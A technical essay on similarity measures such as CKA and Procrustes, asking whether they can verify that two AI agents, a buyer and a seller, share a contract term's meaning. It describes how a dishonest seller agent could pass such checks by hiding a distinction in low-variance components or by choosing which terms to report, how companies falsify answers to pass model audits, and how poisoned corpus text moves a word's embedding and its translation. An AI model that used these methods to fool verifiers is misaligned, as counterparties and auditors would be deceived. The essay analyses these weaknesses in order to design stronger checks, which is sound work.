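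Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the vectors stay in place, that the squared length of their average is 5% of the typical squared length, and that $D$ is 16. The limit is then $1 \times 0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$, whichever direction the other half moves in. After a large move, the inner products in the altered copy depend almost entirely on which group each vector belongs to, so CKA in effect compares the original arrangement with a division into two groups.

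A shift like this need not affect what a network does. The next layer's output stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to the shift. Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They found the flat boundaries that best separate the ten classes, then moved a whole class in a direction that crossed none of them. The same linear classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly, while CKA fell to almost zero. CKA also collapsed when they moved a single image out of 10,000, although that image had to move much further.

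The researchers then trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they wanted. They computed a table $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the same network, chose a target table, and retrained the network with the objective

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{distill}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X), f_\theta(X)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}(\theta) - M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big)$$

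The distillation term penalises outputs that differ from those of the original network $f_{\theta^*}$. The other term penalises distance from the target table, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If accuracy on validation images fell by more than a chosen tolerance, the procedure reduced $\lambda$ to keep the outputs close to the original network's. Otherwise it raised $\lambda$ to bring the table closer to the target.

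These are the test accuracies before and after retraining, in per cent:

| Network and score | Original | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional network, CKA with an RBF kernel | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

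An RBF kernel measures similarity by distance, so only fairly close vectors count as similar. Raising the scores reduced accuracy by half a percentage point at most, but lowering them reduced the transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points, so there is a limit to how far the scores can be changed without losing accuracy. The researchers also produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. On corrupted versions of the images, the three altered convolutional networks averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original.

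Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks behave the same on every input, since both can reach 85% and misclassify different images. The distillation term makes such differences less likely, but a changed decision on one rare kind of input would barely change the average.

The developer of a dishonest seller could use the same method, which kept behaviour fixed in these experiments. The developer would start with a model that acts on the handover meaning of "delivered", use the distillation term to preserve that behaviour, and replace the target table with a high CKA against the buyer's vectors. Davari and colleagues did not try this, and it would probably be harder than what they did. They raised the similarity between layers of one network, so training could adjust both sides of each comparison, but a seller can adjust only its own vectors.

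Their method of raising the score made all the layers of a network similar. When they plotted its last hidden layer, they saw that training had pushed a group of images from a single class far away from all the others, although they had not specified this. A displaced group dominates the variance, so two layers that share one get a high CKA even if the remaining images are arranged differently in each. This suggests that a seller using this trick would raise its overall score without bringing "delivered" any closer to the buyer's "delivered".

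An experiment from the year before lowers the score even more directly. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched an image classifier to itself with a linear layer that initially changed nothing, then trained the layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the classifications correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. Separately trained ResNets that they had stitched together scored higher, averaging 0.922 across layers.

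Noise can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong activity irrelevant to the task, CKA shrinks to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. Honest agents could therefore fail a CKA check merely because one of them also tracks things unrelated to the contract.

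### High scores without the relevant information

Some experiments come closer to a false match because the similarity score is high even though the networks differ in an important way. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, but the layers had visibly different filters, and linear classifiers trained on their outputs reached different accuracies.

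Csiszárik and colleagues point to an even simpler case. Rotating all the vectors in a layer leaves CKA at exactly 1, but the network will usually produce wrong answers because its later layers were trained on the unrotated vectors. This method is crude, since it disrupts nearly every decision the network makes and a seller would want to change only one.

Their stitching experiments also show that a closer geometric match doesn't always mean better performance. They fitted a linear layer between two separately trained networks in two ways. One minimised the distance between the translated vectors and the second network's own vectors. The other started from that solution and minimised errors in the final output. As training on the output improved the stitched network's performance, the geometric fit got worse and CKA fell. Minimising distance ignores where the second network's decision boundaries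 lie, so it can place a vector very near its target but on the wrong side of a boundary.

The most relevant experiment, in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024), optimises the similarity score directly. The researchers started with random numbers and adjusted them, using only the score, until they resembled recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the monkeys' task variables from the artificial data. In one dataset, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either the colour or the motion, and the classifier had to recover which of the two they were attending to.

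For that dataset, CKA and ordinary linear regression scores approached their maximum of 1, but the classifier still performed worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. The artificial data had nearly the same overall geometry as the brain activity but lacked some of the information needed for the task. Even ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave high scores at some settings on conditions it had not been fitted to.

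The cause lies in the principal components. Optimisation for CKA reproduced the largest component first and picked up the smaller ones only when the score was already high. If the task variable depends on a small component, the score can be nearly perfect without it. Cloos and colleagues worked out how much a single component counts. Replace component $k$ with noise of the same variance, and the scores become approximately

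$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is similar to CKA but adds up variances without squaring them. The angular Procrustes score, $1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$, is based on the angle that remains between two sets of vectors after the best rotation. The arccosine is very steep near 1, so a small drop in NBS there lowers the angular score considerably.

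Suppose a space has two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and the smaller one separates handover from receipt. If the seller's model has only noise in that component, CKA is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988, NBS is 0.90, and the angular Procrustes score is about 0.71. If the smaller component has 1% of the variance, CKA is 0.9999 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.91. A buyer using CKA would see no problem in either case.

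Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once on one dataset and found that a high angular Procrustes score forced CKA to be high as well, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that high linear CKA does imply high similarity after the best rotation and rescaling. Both results can hold if the implication becomes strict only when CKA is very close to 1. In the example above, a CKA of 0.988 still allows an angular score of 0.71.

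The score that counted as good also varied by dataset. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, while another needed 0.8, so a buyer would have to calibrate its threshold on agents whose meanings it already knows.

This experiment produces both geometric features that a false match needs, a high similarity score and a missing distinction. The optimised numbers don't belong to an agent or lead to any decisions, so the experiment doesn't test behaviour. Nobody was trying to exclude the task variable, but a seller's developer who wanted to hide a difference could deliberately put it in a low-variance component.

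Earlier work had found the same weakness in a language model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a similarity score by more than the normal difference between BERT models trained from different random starting values.

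CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%. A measure based on canonical correlations detected it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. However, that measure was also very sensitive to the random starting values. It rated the same layer in two models with different starting values as less similar than any two layers within one model, so it would probably reject many honest sellers.

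Ding and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict behaviour on unusual inputs. They trained 100 smaller BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and tested them on sentences with antonyms. The rank correlation between representational distance and difference in accuracy was 0.24 for Procrustes, 0.23 for CKA and 0.20 for the canonical correlation measure. On sentences involving numbers, none exceeded 0.13. Similarity on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to behaviour on unusual ones. Contract disputes tend to arise in unusual cases too, such as when a parcel disappears between handover and receipt.

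### Translators that make different models look alike

The buyer's agent may also create some of the similarity itself if it uses a flexible translator. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is with 20 image models and a large collection of human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out.

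For each model, the researchers fitted a linear transformation so that the model's similarities between pictures predicted the human choices as well as possible. They then used one transformed model to generate artificial choices with about as much randomness as human choices. Finally, they fitted new transformations for all 20 models and compared how well each model predicted the artificial choices. If a good fit identified the right representation, the model that generated the choices should have predicted them best.

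With a few thousand training trials, it won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The rate stayed below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% even with 4.2 million. Limiting every model to 500 principal components, so that all the transformations had the same number of adjustable values, didn't help.

The fitting had moved all the models towards one human-like geometry. Models that started far from it changed the most and were the hardest to identify from their own data. Less flexible transformations distinguished the models better but predicted human choices less accurately. Accurate prediction isn't the buyer's aim, so the buyer should use a rotation and accept a poorer fit.

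The percentages don't apply directly to contracts, because the artificial choices were noisy and a seller's vectors don't have to be. Avitan and Golan note that earlier simulations with noiseless activations identified the right model more often.

### Whether newer measures repair the faults

Most of these experiments are several years old, and researchers have since proposed measures that avoid particular faults of CKA. They have been most successful in fixing its sensitivity to outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) repeats the kind of test that Davari and colleagues used, with 2% of the points perturbed and the rest left identical. As the perturbation grew, CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours dropped to nearly zero, which shows that a local measure isn't automatically robust. Ordinal scores depend only on the order of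 similarities, not their size, and the share of outliers limits how far they can fall.

Unbiased versions of CKA correct the inflation of scores when there are few inputs, as Gröger and colleagues explain, but they don't remove the excessive weight on large components. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied unbiased CKA to brain recordings and still found that it favoured regions with a few dominant components over regions with finer structure. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), which addresses the accuracy of estimates from limited samples, notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator and that dividing by the scale of each space increases the number of samples needed. Neither correction would expose a single misplaced term, because each only improves the estimate of an average.

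Another recent result describes what CKA does with small disagreements. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the shortfall from a perfect score has two parts when both are small. One arises when the two models agree on the order of all distances but stretch them differently, for instance by making long distances longer. The other comes from real disagreement about the order and is approximately

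$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the disagreement and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of distances. If the disagreement is a tenth of the spread, it lowers CKA by only 0.005. Harmless stretching can easily cost more than that, so a buyer could not tell from the score which of the two it was looking at.

*Contravariance Theory* warns that, for most of these measures, a score computed from a finite list of inputs is evidence only about those inputs, unless the list is rich enough to determine the rest. The paper also proves that two networks that compute the same function can have a linear CKA close to zero, because duplicating some internal features changes how much weight they get in the score.

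### One term among a thousand

A small calculation shows how little one misplaced term affects an overall score. Suppose the buyer's agent represents 1,000 terms by vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. The seller's agent uses the same vectors, except that it gives "delivered" the same vector as "dispatched". This seller hides nothing, since its vectors show that it takes delivery to mean handover to the carrier.

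The buyer's table of inner products $K$ has 1,000 ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The seller's table $L$ is the same but has two extra ones, where "delivered" meets "dispatched". Ignoring the centring step,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{1000}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{1002}} = \sqrt{\frac{1000}{1002}} \approx 0.999$$

and centring doesn't change the result to three decimal places. The stricter measure does only a little better, with an angular Procrustes score of about 0.978. An ordinal score would also stay near 1, because it limits the influence of any small group of points by design. The property that protects it from outliers makes it almost useless for finding one changed term.

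No practical CKA threshold could separate this seller from an honest one that agrees with the buyer. Csiszárik and colleagues' stitched ResNets, none of which was built to deceive, had CKA values with a standard deviation of 0.098. The misplaced term lowers CKA by about a hundredth of that.

Now suppose the seller's "delivered" points in exactly the right direction but is ten times as long as the other vectors. Again without centring,

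$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{999 + 10^2}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{999 + 10^4}} \approx 0.33$$

If the vector grows without limit, CKA approaches about 0.03, in agreement with the theorem of Davari and colleagues. So the score barely changes when "delivered" takes on another term's meaning, but drops sharply when only the length of its vector changes. The per-term check uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on length.

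The per-term check gives the right result in both cases if the buyer fits the map without the tested term. In the first case, a rotation fitted to the other 999 terms places the seller's "delivered" exactly on the buyer's "dispatched", so the term fails. In the second, the lengthened vector points in the right direction, so the term passes. If the buyer includes "delivered" when fitting the map, the best rotation in the first case tilts to fit the false pair. The seller's "delivered" then lands halfway between the buyer's "delivered" and "dispatched", and the check ends in a tie.

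The buyer can also score each term without a map. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a method that takes one item, lists its similarities to all the others in each model, and compares the two lists. If the buyer compares the lists by cosine, "delivered" and "dispatched" each score about 0.71, while the other 998 terms score 1. This narrows the problem to two terms but doesn't show which one moved. Averaging all 1,000 scores would give 0.999 again.

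Both methods depend on a term's relations to other terms. If the seller had exchanged the vectors of "delivered" and "dispatched" instead of copying one, its table of inner products would be identical to the buyer's, and CKA and every pointwise score would be exactly 1. A rotation fitted to the other 998 terms couldn't detect the exchange either, because those terms' vectors are perpendicular to the last two and contain no information about where they belong. In real vocabularies, "delivered" has some similarity to terms such as "doorstep", "signature" and "received". The per-term check is only as strong as those relations, and it works best when some of them differ between the two meanings.

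An overall score can indicate to the buyer that two spaces have little in common, but it can't establish that they share the meaning of a particular term. The per-term check at least rejects a seller like the one that copied the vector of "dispatched", because that seller's geometry shows the handover meaning without disguise.

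## Choosing which terms to show

The per-term check depends on which words the buyer can compare with "delivered", so a seller that helps choose those words can leave out the ones that would reveal a difference in meaning. In selective reporting, every vector the seller sends is genuine, but the choice of terms gives a false impression.

Suppose the seller's "delivered", translated into the buyer's space, has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the buyer's "dispatched" and 0.72 with the buyer's "delivered". If both words are candidates, the term fails because "dispatched" is closer. If the two sides search only a list that the seller drew up, and "dispatched" isn't on it, the nearest word is "delivered" and the term passes. The buyer can prevent this without the seller's help by searching its own whole vocabulary.

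The map between the two spaces is harder to protect. If the seller chooses the terms used to fit it, the seller also chooses which dimensions the buyer can test. A rotation fitted to 200 terms in a 512-dimensional space is determined only in the dimensions those terms span, which is at most 200. Many rotations fit equally well in the other dimensions, of which there are at least 312, so the buyer learns little from the check about any part of "delivered" that lies there.

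The seller can also inflate the average by choosing which terms to submit. If only 6,000 of its 10,000 terms match the buyer's, it can submit 200 of those and reach a precision@1 of 1.00. It would have to know which terms match, but it could estimate this from a public embedding model that resembles the buyer's.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

Several experiments show how much a similarity score can depend on the inputs. The researchers chose the inputs in all of them, so none involved a reporter that was trying to pass a check.

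*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest thing to a false match. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates the distances between items within each system and correlates the two tables. The researchers trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and others on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position revealed the class. These other networks learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and performing near chance when it was absent.

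In one condition, the researchers searched for ten pixel positions whose distances from one another correlated above 0.90 with the normal network's distances between the ten classes. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was close to the score between two normally trained networks, but on images without the pixel it was low. The networks were the same in both tests, so whoever chose the images determined whether the networks looked alike.

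Contract terms can have the same problem. If every situation in the probe set is a completed delivery, then in each one the carrier has taken the parcel and the customer has received it. An agent that tracks handover and one that tracks receipt could then arrange all the situations alike.

Dujmović and colleagues had to fit the pixel positions to the normal network's geometry, which a seller may not know. But in another experiment they used only the hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for animate things near each other and far from those for inanimate things. On 92 images, networks that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. A seller could work out a hierarchy of contract terms from a textbook. The researchers say their results don't establish whether such confounds explain the high scores in published studies.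 They also controlled both the training data and the test images, so the experiment involved more than selective reporting.

An example from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, isolates the effect of selection. Four artificial neurons respond to directions on a circle, and their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferences by an angle $\varphi$ loses no information. For two inputs at right angles, the similarity of their representations is

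$$\rho(\varphi) = \sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

which is 0 when $\varphi$ is 0 and 0.5 when $\varphi$ is 45 degrees. For two inputs in opposite directions, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity is always 0. Now compare a network at 0 degrees with one at 45. Someone who showed only a pair of opposite inputs would report identical geometry, while someone who showed a pair at right angles would report the largest difference possible. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of inputs could "mask or exaggerate" the effect.

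They also trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference in $\varphi$ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with $\varphi$ (0.03), so the differences in geometry did not affect how well the networks did their task. The effect shrinks quickly in larger networks. With 100 equally broad neurons, the researchers' formula gives a range of only 0.0006 instead of 0.5. But training sometimes silenced or merged most of the neurons until only about four distinct ones remained, which restored the full effect.

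Ordinary training can unintentionally make an important distinction hard to see. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for only about 5%.

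This imbalance also affects similarity scores. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some comparisons, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cloos and colleagues had to optimise artificial data to get a high score when a distinction was missing, but here normal training produced nearly the same result.

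Features that were present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The distinction between handover and receipt matters only while a parcel is on its way, so it may well be both rare and weakly represented. A probe set that mixes shipping, payment and warranty terms would then mostly measure the easy differences among those topics, so the seller would prefer as varied a list as possible. The buyer can improve the test by holding the easy feature constant. In the example with 50% and 5%, this would raise the hard feature's share of the remaining variance to about 10%.

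*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) gives the most realistic estimate of how much scores vary. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, then correlated the results between collections. The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). Pairs that were relatively similar on one collection therefore tended to be relatively similar on others, but this correlation leaves about 43% of the variation unexplained. Scores varied most for moderately similar pairs, so a seller that was neither clearly similar nor clearly different would gain most from choosing the collection.

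The relation between similarity and performance also depended on the images. Model pairs with high CKA tended to have similar accuracy on collections from a single domain, such as flowers, but the relation was weak on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, where many pairs performed well despite low similarity. This is a reason to use a narrow probe set about shipping rather than a broad sample of commercial language, although the evidence comes from images and concerns overall accuracy, not agreement on individual decisions.

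### The odds of drawing an altered term

If the seller can't be trusted to choose the terms, the simplest alternative is to draw them at random. Suppose the seller's agent uses a vocabulary of 10,000 terms and acts on an altered meaning for 5 of them. Assume for now that an altered term always fails when the buyer tests it. If the buyer tests 200 terms, the chance of drawing at least one altered term is

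$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{9995}{200}}{\binom{10000}{200}} \approx 1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or about 9.6%. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to test about 4,500 terms, nearly half the vocabulary.

A small chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Let $G$ be what the seller gains if nobody notices and $L$ what it loses if the buyer finds out. Cheating has a negative expected value when

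$$(1-p)\,G < p\,L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

| Terms tested | Chance of drawing at least one altered term | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6% | 9.4 G |
| 500 | 22.6% | 3.4 G |
| 1,000 | 41.0% | 1.4 G |
| 2,000 | 67.2% | 0.5 G |
| 4,500 | 95.0% | 0.05 G |

The seller decides how many terms to alter, and altering fewer lowers the risk of being caught. If the seller alters only "delivered", a sample of 200 terms includes it 2% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 49 times the gain to deter the seller.

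Penalties of this size are hard to justify because an honest seller's terms can also fail by accident. If 1% of them do, a sample of 200 contains at least one failure 87% of the time. With a penalty of 9.4 $G$ for any failure, an honest seller would expect to lose about 8 $G$ and would refuse the check. The buyer would do better to ask what a failed term means and write the answer into the contract. An explicit definition also removes much of the gain from cheating, at least if the contract is enforceable.

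Random sampling gives each of the 10,000 terms an equal chance of being tested, but the buyer has money at stake on only a few. Suppose the contract contains 40 significant terms, including "delivered". Testing all 40 guarantees that "delivered" is tested, and takes a fifth of the work of testing a random sample of 200.

A failure among the contract's own terms is also better evidence that a term was altered. In the random sample, the buyer expects two accidental failures and only 0.1 altered terms, so about 5% of failures involve an altered term. Among the 40 contract terms, the buyer expects 0.4 accidental failures and the one altered term, so the share is about 70%. Testing the entire vocabulary wouldn't have this advantage, because it would produce roughly 100 accidental failures alongside the 5 altered terms.

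The contract's terms have to include the words used in its definitions. If the contract defines "delivered" as "received at the buyer's address", a seller could alter "received" instead of "delivered".

All of these figures assume that the test recognises an altered term. Let $s$ be the chance that an altered term fails when the buyer tests it. The chance of detection with 200 random terms is then approximately

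$$p \approx 1 - (1 - 0.02\,s)^5$$

At $s = 0.5$, the chance of detection falls to 4.9%, and the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter the agent. At $s = 0$, the chance is zero even if the buyer tests all 10,000 terms, so no penalty can deter the agent. An agent that leaves the vector for "delivered" unchanged and alters only its action rule has $s$ no higher than the accidental failure rate, whichever terms the buyer tests.

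### Who chooses, and when

When the seller chooses, a pass is almost worthless. Any seller with 200 matching terms can produce one, whatever its agent means by "delivered".

Having the buyer choose the terms solves the problem of relevance, but the seller can prepare if it learns the list too early. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company reacting to the questions it expected. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Japanese regulators chose keywords and celebrity names to search Meta's advertisement library for scams, and Meta tracked which ones they used. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they turned up, without introducing systematic scam filtering.

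The seller should therefore commit to its vectors before it learns which ones the buyer will examine. It can send the buyer a digest, a short code computed from the complete table of vectors. If any vector later changed, the digest would no longer match. The two sides then draw terms at random, or the buyer names them, and the seller reveals the corresponding vectors. This prevents the seller from omitting terms or adjusting their vectors after seeing which were chosen. It doesn't prove that the vectors come from the model that makes the seller's decisions.

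A random draw after commitment is hard for either side to manipulate, but the detection rate stays at 9.6%. The buyer does better by naming the contract's terms and adding a random sample to discourage alterations elsewhere. Keeping the choice of terms secret adds little for "delivered", because both sides have read the contract and the seller knows the buyer will test that word. Secrecy is more useful for the surrounding terms and for descriptions of situations, such as a parcel left with a neighbour or seized at a border. But no table can cover every such description, so the seller would have to commit to the model itself.

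### What audits of strategic companies can guarantee

Research on auditing has addressed a similar problem, in which a regulator tests a company's model and the company may change its answers to pass. Most of the formal results concern demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. These results apply to decisions rather than vectors, but the calculations are similar to the buyer's.

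In the 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers a company must falsify. Let $d$ be the true gap between the groups on the regulator's test cases, $\varepsilon$ the gap that the regulator permits, and $n_{\min}$ the number of cases in the smaller group. Each false answer reduces the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, so the company needs at least

$$m \ge \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

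false answers. With 400 cases split evenly, two false answers are enough to hide an excess of 0.01.

The regulator can mix in $k$ cases, called canaries, for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. If the company fails to recognise a canary with probability $q$, the chance of catching $m$ false answers among $n$ cases is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k$$

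With two false answers among 400 and 20 canaries that the company can't recognise, the chance of detection is about 9.5%. The formula has the same structure as the sampling calculation, and a small number of alterations is hard to find for the same reason.

The researchers propose hiding which cases the regulator checks. The company answers a much larger set of candidate cases and commits to its answers with a digest. The regulator then collects the subset it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones were read. By the same bound, hiding an excess of 0.01 across 4,000 evenly split candidates takes at least 20 false answers instead of two. The company needs still more false answers to be confident that an unknown subset of 400 will pass.

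This protection is weaker for a contract term. The company in the audit has to move an average, so a larger candidate set forces it to lie more often. But a seller that wants to be paid early needs to alter only one term, however many others the buyer could ask about. Hiding the selection stops the seller from leaving out inconvenient terms but doesn't force it to alter more of them.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit. They consider a company that answers truthfully during the audit and may replace its model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers on the audited cases, because the regulator could ask about those again. The regulator therefore wants to choose cases that leave the company as little freedom as possible on everything else. But if the company's models are flexible enough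 to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing cases does better than random sampling, even if it adapts each question to the previous answers. This is because the answer to one question places no restriction on the answer to another.

Testing the contract's own terms still has an advantage, because the theorem concerns an average over the whole population. A buyer with 40 terms at stake can test all of them and doesn't need to generalise. But the theorem does apply to the situations in which those terms might arise, which are far too numerous to test. If the seller's agent can learn arbitrary exceptions, correct behaviour for a parcel on a truck doesn't guarantee correct behaviour for a parcel on a ship. Large language models are probably flexible enough to make this a realistic concern. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions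 and see the answers.

An auditor can also use prior knowledge to detect manipulation. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor starts with a set of models it could reasonably expect to find and checks whether the answers fit any of them. The paper also notes that a company can manipulate its answers more easily when it receives all the questions at once, and that the auditor then can't base later questions on earlier answers. This is a reason for the buyer to request vectors in several rounds after the seller has committed to them.

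The buyer can look up where public embedding models place "delivered", which gives it some prior knowledge. But Godinot and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that such knowledge exposes manipulation only if the audited company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. The seller can look up the same public models, so it may therefore know what the buyer expects.

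## Poisoning experiments that move a word's position and its translation

A seller that knows where other models place "delivered" still has to get a model to place the word there, which it can try to do through the model's training text. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, showed that an attacker who adds text to a public corpus can choose which words lie next to a given word in the embedding space. The same attack can determine how the word translates into another space, which is what a per-term check tests.

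### How added text moves a word

The attack targets static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. GloVe, a common method for learning them, starts by counting how often words appear near each other. Write $C_{uv}$ for the count for words $u$ and $v$, with closer pairs counting for more. For every word, GloVe learns a word vector $w$, a context vector $c$ and biases $b$ and $b'$ that correct for how common the word is, so that

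$$w_u\cdot c_v + b_u + b'_v \approx \log C_{uv}$$

The word's embedding is the sum $w_u + c_u$. Multiplying out the inner product of two embeddings gives

$$(w_u + c_u)\cdot(w_v + c_v) = \underbrace{(w_u\cdot c_v + c_u\cdot w_v)}_{\text{first-order}} + \underbrace{(w_u\cdot w_v + c_u\cdot c_v)}_{\text{second-order}}$$

Two words have high first-order proximity when they often appear together, as "polar" and "bear" do, and high second-order proximity when they appear with the same other words, even if they rarely appear together. In a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is one of the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", although it ranks only 3,675th in how strongly it co-occurs with "horrible". GloVe places such words close together because its objective for a word depends only on that word's row of co-occurrence counts, so two words with the same row get nearly the same vector.

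An attacker needs to predict these distances without retraining the model for every change. Schuster and colleagues build a table with entries

$$M_{uv} = \max(\log C_{uv} - b_u - b_v,\; 0)$$

and estimate the similarity of $u$ and $v$ as the average of two quantities: the entry $M_{uv}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cosine similarity between rows $u$ and $v$ of the table. Over 250,000 word pairs, the estimate had a correlation of 0.56 with the real similarity in GloVe. That is only moderate, but the attack needs no more than that raising the estimate also raises the real similarity.

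Because of the logarithm, once the entry is above zero, the earliest added co-occurrences raise it the most. If the biases were 2 and 3, for example, the entry would stay at zero until the count passed $e^5$, or about 148. Another 148 co-occurrences would raise it by 0.69, and raising it by 0.69 again would take 296 more.

A search procedure starts with no additions and repeatedly raises whichever count increases similarity most relative to the text it requires. It then converts the counts into short sequences of words. Some sequences contain only the attacked word and its target, while others surround the attacked word with ten words chosen to make its row of counts resemble the target's.

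The researchers tested this on 100 random pairs drawn from the 100,000 most common words in Wikipedia. Before the attack, the median attacked word was the 192,073rd nearest neighbour of its target. After they added at most 1,250 sequences per pair, the median rank was 2, and 72 of the 100 words were among their target's ten nearest neighbours. Word2vec, another method for learning static embeddings, was harder to manipulate. In its most common variant, the median rank was 37 with the same limit on added sequences and 10 with twice that limit.

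The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data. With a random tenth of Wikipedia and different GloVe settings, the median rank was still 2 and 75 words reached the top ten. Planning for the wrong embedding method weakened the attack much more. Additions planned for word2vec gave a median rank of 110 in GloVe, and additions planned for GloVe gave 152 in word2vec. The words still moved very far from where they began, but a per-term check accepts only the nearest neighbour, so most of them would fail it.

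Moving an established word may also take a lot of added text. In an experiment with tweets, Schuster and colleagues tried to move about 65 company names towards place names. Before the attack, a system that labels names from their embeddings mistook 4 of the companies for places. It mistook 5 when the additions were at most a fortieth of a name's existing occurrences, and 22 when they were up to half, with a cap of 5,000. "Delivered" is a common word, so a seller would probably need far more text to move it than to place a new word.

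### Choosing the translation

The translation experiment relies on the fact that a map between two spaces keeps neighbours close together. If an invented English word lies next to "bread", a map that sends "bread" to the Spanish "pan" will probably send the invented word there too, so the attacker only has to change the English corpus.

Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia and used existing embeddings for Spanish, German and Italian. They fitted a map between English and each language using 5,000 known word pairs, and took each word's nearest neighbour in the other language as its translation. They chose 50 English target words and invented a word to pair with each. They added text to the training corpus to make each invented word its target's nearest neighbour in English. The attack succeeded if the invented word had the same translation as its target.

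| Language | Targets translated correctly (nearest word) | Attacks that succeeded among these | Targets translated correctly (ten nearest words) | Attacks that succeeded among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 94% | 85% |
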